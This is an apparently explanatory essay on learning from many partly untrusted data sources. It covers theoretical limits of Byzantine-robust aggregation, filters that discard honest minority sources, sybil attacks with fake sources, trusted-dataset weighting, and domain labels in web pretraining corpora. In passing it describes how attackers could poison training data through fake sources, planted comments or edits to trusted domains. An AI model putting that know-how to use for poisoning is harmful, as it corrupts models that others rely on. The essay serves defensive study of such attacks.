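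A better filter can't fully solve this. Suppose nine hospitals report an average of 0 on some scale and the tenth reports 5. The right average for all honest hospitals is 0.5 if the tenth is honest and has unusual patients, and 0 if it is lying. The reports are the same in both cases, so whatever number the trainer chooses is off by at least 0.25 in one of them, no matter how many patients each report covers.

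Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). "Byzantine" describes a participant that may send anything, through malice or a fault. They measure disagreement between honest sources by comparing their gradients, which show how each source's data would change the model. The worst-case error is at least proportional to α × ζ², where α is the corrupted share and ζ² is the average squared difference between one honest source's gradient and the average of all honest ones. Longer training doesn't reduce this error. A newer lower bound, in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), also grows with the corrupted share and the disagreement.

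Disagreement also reduces the number of corrupted sources that any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe it with two numbers. G measures how much honest sources disagree even when the model is as good as it can be for all of them together, and B measures how much faster they diverge when the model is further from that point. A guarantee is possible only if

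α < 1 / (2 + B²)

and the error is then at least proportional to

α × G² / (1 − (2 + B²) × α)

The limit is the familiar one half when B is 0, a third when B is 1, and a sixth when B is 2. When α is 0.1, raising B from 0 to 2 doubles the minimum error.

In the second formula, if one model can fit every honest source perfectly, G is 0 and the minimum error disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues expect models with far more parameters than the data requires to fit this well. Towards the end of training, data from every honest source then produces only small changes to the model, so an attacker's contribution stands out. But if two hospitals label the same kind of X-ray differently, a model can fit both only by recognising which hospital an image came from, the shortcut that makes models fail at new hospitals.

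### Which sources a filter discards

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that a server can mistake an honest participant with outlying data for a malicious one. Methods that favour typical contributions suppress such participants even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits using 20 honest participants, with data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When each participant had a different mix of digits, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%. The model trained with the median had in effect learned only the most common digits.

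Attackers can exploit this without sending anything false. In another test, 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant exactly, so that its data seemed more typical than it was. Accuracy was 64.3% with the median and 92.7% with plain averaging. Averaging the contributions in random pairs before taking the median raised the median's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6% with attackers, and from 80.4% to 95.6% without them. However, one corrupted contribution corrupts its pair's average, so pairing can nearly double the corrupted share.

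Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight ways of combining updates on medical data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions. In the heart-disease data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients, and its updates were the most unusual. It had about half of an equal share of influence under a median that ignored size, and no influence under a median weighted by the number of patients.

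The discounted source can be the largest one. In a collection of skin images, the largest centre had 53.4% of the training data and the most unusual updates, so the unweighted median gave it only about half of an equal share. The weighted median followed that centre, because it held more than half of the weight. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. If a method weights hospitals by their number of patients, and one corrupted hospital has most of the patients, the result isn't protected even when most hospitals are honest.

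Malkani also found that leaving out an honest hospital, Cleveland, lowered the unweighted median's accuracy by 19.1 points in the heart-disease project. When Cleveland stayed in and attacked, the result was no worse than leaving it out, so a filter that excluded an honest Cleveland by mistake would do about as much harm as the attack it was meant to stop. Hospitals that stayed out also lost up to 34.4 points of accuracy on their own heart patients. Losing one hospital would usually matter less in a pool of hundreds, and the exact figures may not carry over to large neural networks because the models were simple.

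Phone users who write in a minority dialect have the same problem. If 20% of phones hold dialect text, each of them resembles at most a fifth of the others, short of the half that the filter requires. With 50 phrases per phone, the filter may not detect the difference. With thousands, it would exclude the dialect phones, and the keyboard would learn only from the other 80%.

*FUSE* (2026) measured how often defenses rejected honest contributions among the fifth that the shared model fitted worst. A screen based on the size of updates rejected 22% to 36% of them, and up to 92% under one attack, while catching 61% to 69% of the malicious updates. The paper's own method rejected at most 9.7% of these honest contributions and caught at least 85.7% of the malicious ones, so a learner can lose far fewer honest contributions than with a simple screen and still catch more malicious ones.

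A learner could also train a separate model for each group. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Qiao that, when honest sources have different inputs but the same correct labels, a learner can protect a separate model for each source but not a single shared one. But a model for one dialect would have less data, and an attacker would need far fewer phones to outnumber the honest ones in that group.

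### Fake sources

The filter also works only if most sources are honest, so an attacker can defeat it by adding enough fake ones, which researchers call a sybil attack. Suppose a pool has 100 honest sources and an attacker adds 120 fake ones with nearly identical false data. Each fake source is close to 119 of the 219 others, more than half, so it passes. Each honest source is close to only 99 of the 219 others, so it fails. The filter therefore raises the share of false sources used in training from 55% to 100%.

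How easily someone can do this depends on who checks identities. Inventing 120 hospitals should be hard if the trainer deals with each hospital directly. Surgisphere could claim 671 hospitals because everyone dealt only with Surgisphere. Device checks make this harder on phones than on the web, where one person can hold many domains or accounts. Graf and colleagues compare their comment attack to a social botnet, in which one operator runs many accounts through the same public forms as everyone else.

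A trainer can also distrust sources that agree too closely. Two honest hospitals treat different people, even if their patients are similar, so identical errors or long identical passages suggest a common origin. A careful attacker would vary the text to avoid this check. Honest websites often copy each other, so counting copies as one source would remove some genuine confirmation, but it would stop a news agency's report reprinted on 200 websites from counting as 200 independent reports.

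### A small trusted dataset

If half or more of the data may be false, a trainer can't tell from the data alone which records to believe. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) covers this case. False records can shift an average only slightly if they resemble the genuine ones, and they form a separate cluster if they are very different. A program can therefore produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of them roughly right, even if most of the data is false. A few records that the trainer has checked may then be enough to choose between them.

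If the temperature readings in a pool cluster around 34, 37 and 40 °C, a few checked readings near 37 would be enough to choose the right cluster. The number of checked readings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate clusters. Fake sources can't override the checked readings by outnumbering them, because the trainer chose those readings.

This method doesn't need source labels, so a trusted dataset can make up for part of what merging loses. But the guarantee is loose. For an estimated average, the error is up to about σ/√g, ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ is the spread of the genuine readings and g is their share of the data. If a tenth of the readings are genuine and their spread is 0.5 degrees, this bound is about 1.6 degrees, and adding more records of the same quality doesn't lower it.

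Konstantinov and Lampert combined source labels with trusted data. Their method gives each source a weight w_i and chooses the weights, which add up to 1, to minimise

Σ w_i × d_i + λ × √(Σ w_i² / m_i)

Here d_i is the discrepancy between source i and the trusted dataset, and m_i is the number of records from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many records. The trainer sets λ by testing on the trusted data. A very large λ has the same effect as merging everything. If the trusted dataset is one of the sources, setting λ to 0 means training on it alone.

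They first tested the method on customer reviews of 957 Amazon products, predicting whether each review was positive. For each product in turn, they used 100 of its reviews as trusted data and added 100 reviews from each of the other 956 products. Their method was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for merging everything. Methods based on medians were wrong about 33% of the time. The gain was small, but adding nearly 100,000 reviews had made the merged model worse than one trained on 100 relevant ones. Nobody had falsified the added reviews, which did harm because they were less relevant.

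The second test used 37,322 photographs of animals and 85 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal is black. Konstantinov and Lampert divided most of the images into 60 groups of 500, used one group as trusted data and corrupted some of the other 59. For each question they tried six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colours, which made 510 combinations. The table shows the number of combinations in which their method was clearly better than each alternative.

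| Corrupted groups, out of 59 | Better than merging everything | Better than trusted data alone | Better than the median of separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 505 | 179 |
| 30 | 370 | 487 | 432 |
| 50 | 468 | 442 | 502 |
| 59 | 484 | 0 | 497 |

In the remaining combinations the two methods were about equal, and none of these three alternatives was clearly better. The method still worked with 50 of the 59 groups corrupted, far beyond the limit of one half. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as the trusted data alone, which was the best possible result. However, these were simple linear models, and the corruption was not designed to get around the defence.

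Trusted data can be hard to get. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources*, object that for a group of medical centres, each with its own patients, creating a common reference dataset would violate privacy and would not be feasible anyway. Konstantinov and Lampert had suggested sending the trusted data to the sources and letting each calculate its own discrepancy from that data, so that patient records stay where they are. Because a dishonest hospital could report a false result, they propose running the calculation on secure hardware.

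Nguyen and colleagues use no reference and treat each source's contribution as a noisy measurement of an unknown truth. They estimate the truth, give less weight to sources far from the estimate, and repeat both steps until the weights settle. This takes little compute, but an honest hospital with unusual data can again lose weight. A second version estimates which sources tend to err together, so that hospitals with overlapping records don't count as fully independent. That could also help against fake copies.

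A trusted dataset has gaps too. If all of it comes from one city hospital, the method will favour hospitals with similar patients and scanners. A keyboard maker that wants to keep a minority dialect has to include it in the trusted text. This is easier than getting the dialect past a majority-based filter, but somebody has to know that the dialect exists.

### Domain names as source labels

A web corpus could use each page's domain name as its source label. Crawlers record the address anyway, so keeping it takes little extra effort. Some developers have trained models with these labels, mainly so that the models learn more from the same text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The average test score was 56.7 with the domain name, 56.8 with the full address and 56.2 with only the domain's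 ending, such as "org". In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

One possible explanation is that the model learns which sources are useful and relies more on them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) also raise this possibility in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. If so, a model might partly protect itself from bad websites, provided it can identify each page's source.

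The evidence for this is mixed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* got similar results when it replaced the domain with a two- or three-word topic written by another model, and a topic doesn't indicate whether a source is trustworthy. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from broader topic labels. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain mostly indicates a page's format and quality, the rest of the address mostly indicates its topic, and a model gains most from having both.

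A model that relies more on some domains could also be easier to corrupt. If an attacker got a false claim onto one of those domains, the domain's reputation would give the claim more influence. Similarly, when developers repeat Wikipedia's text several times in training, they also repeat any false claims an attacker has added to it.

No one seems to have published results from running a source filter like the one in the theorems on a pretraining corpus. The web breaks all three of the filter's assumptions. Honest domains differ far more than hospitals do. A radio blog, a court archive and a recipe site have almost nothing in common, so few domains would be similar to half of the others. Most domains also supply few records. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive has about 65 pages per registered domain on average, which makes the web more like the million phones than the hundred hospitals.

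The majority condition fails too, since a group with many websites, such as the Pravda network, can outnumber independent sites on a subject that few others cover. The labels can also be wrong, because comments and reprints put one party's text under other owners' domain names. If planted comments reached more than half of the domains in a corpus, α would exceed one half and the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply, even though nearly every sentence was genuine.

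Developers could realistically use domain labels in more modest ways. A developer could compare only websites on the same subject, group domains that share an owner or text, and limit how much any one group contributes. It could also train small models with and without a suspicious group and compare their answers on the subjects that group writes about. None of these methods has a proven guarantee, and all of them require the developer to keep the labels. A developer that has one model rewrite pages to train another would have to attach each page's label to the rewritten text.

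Developers already use a kind of trusted dataset when they train a quality classifier on examples of good writing. The classifier scores pages one at a time, so it can't detect that 200 pages repeat one party's claim. Checking whole web domains against a small set of verified facts would be closer to what Konstantinov and Lampert tested. The set would need to cover the subjects an attacker might choose, which nobody knows in advance.
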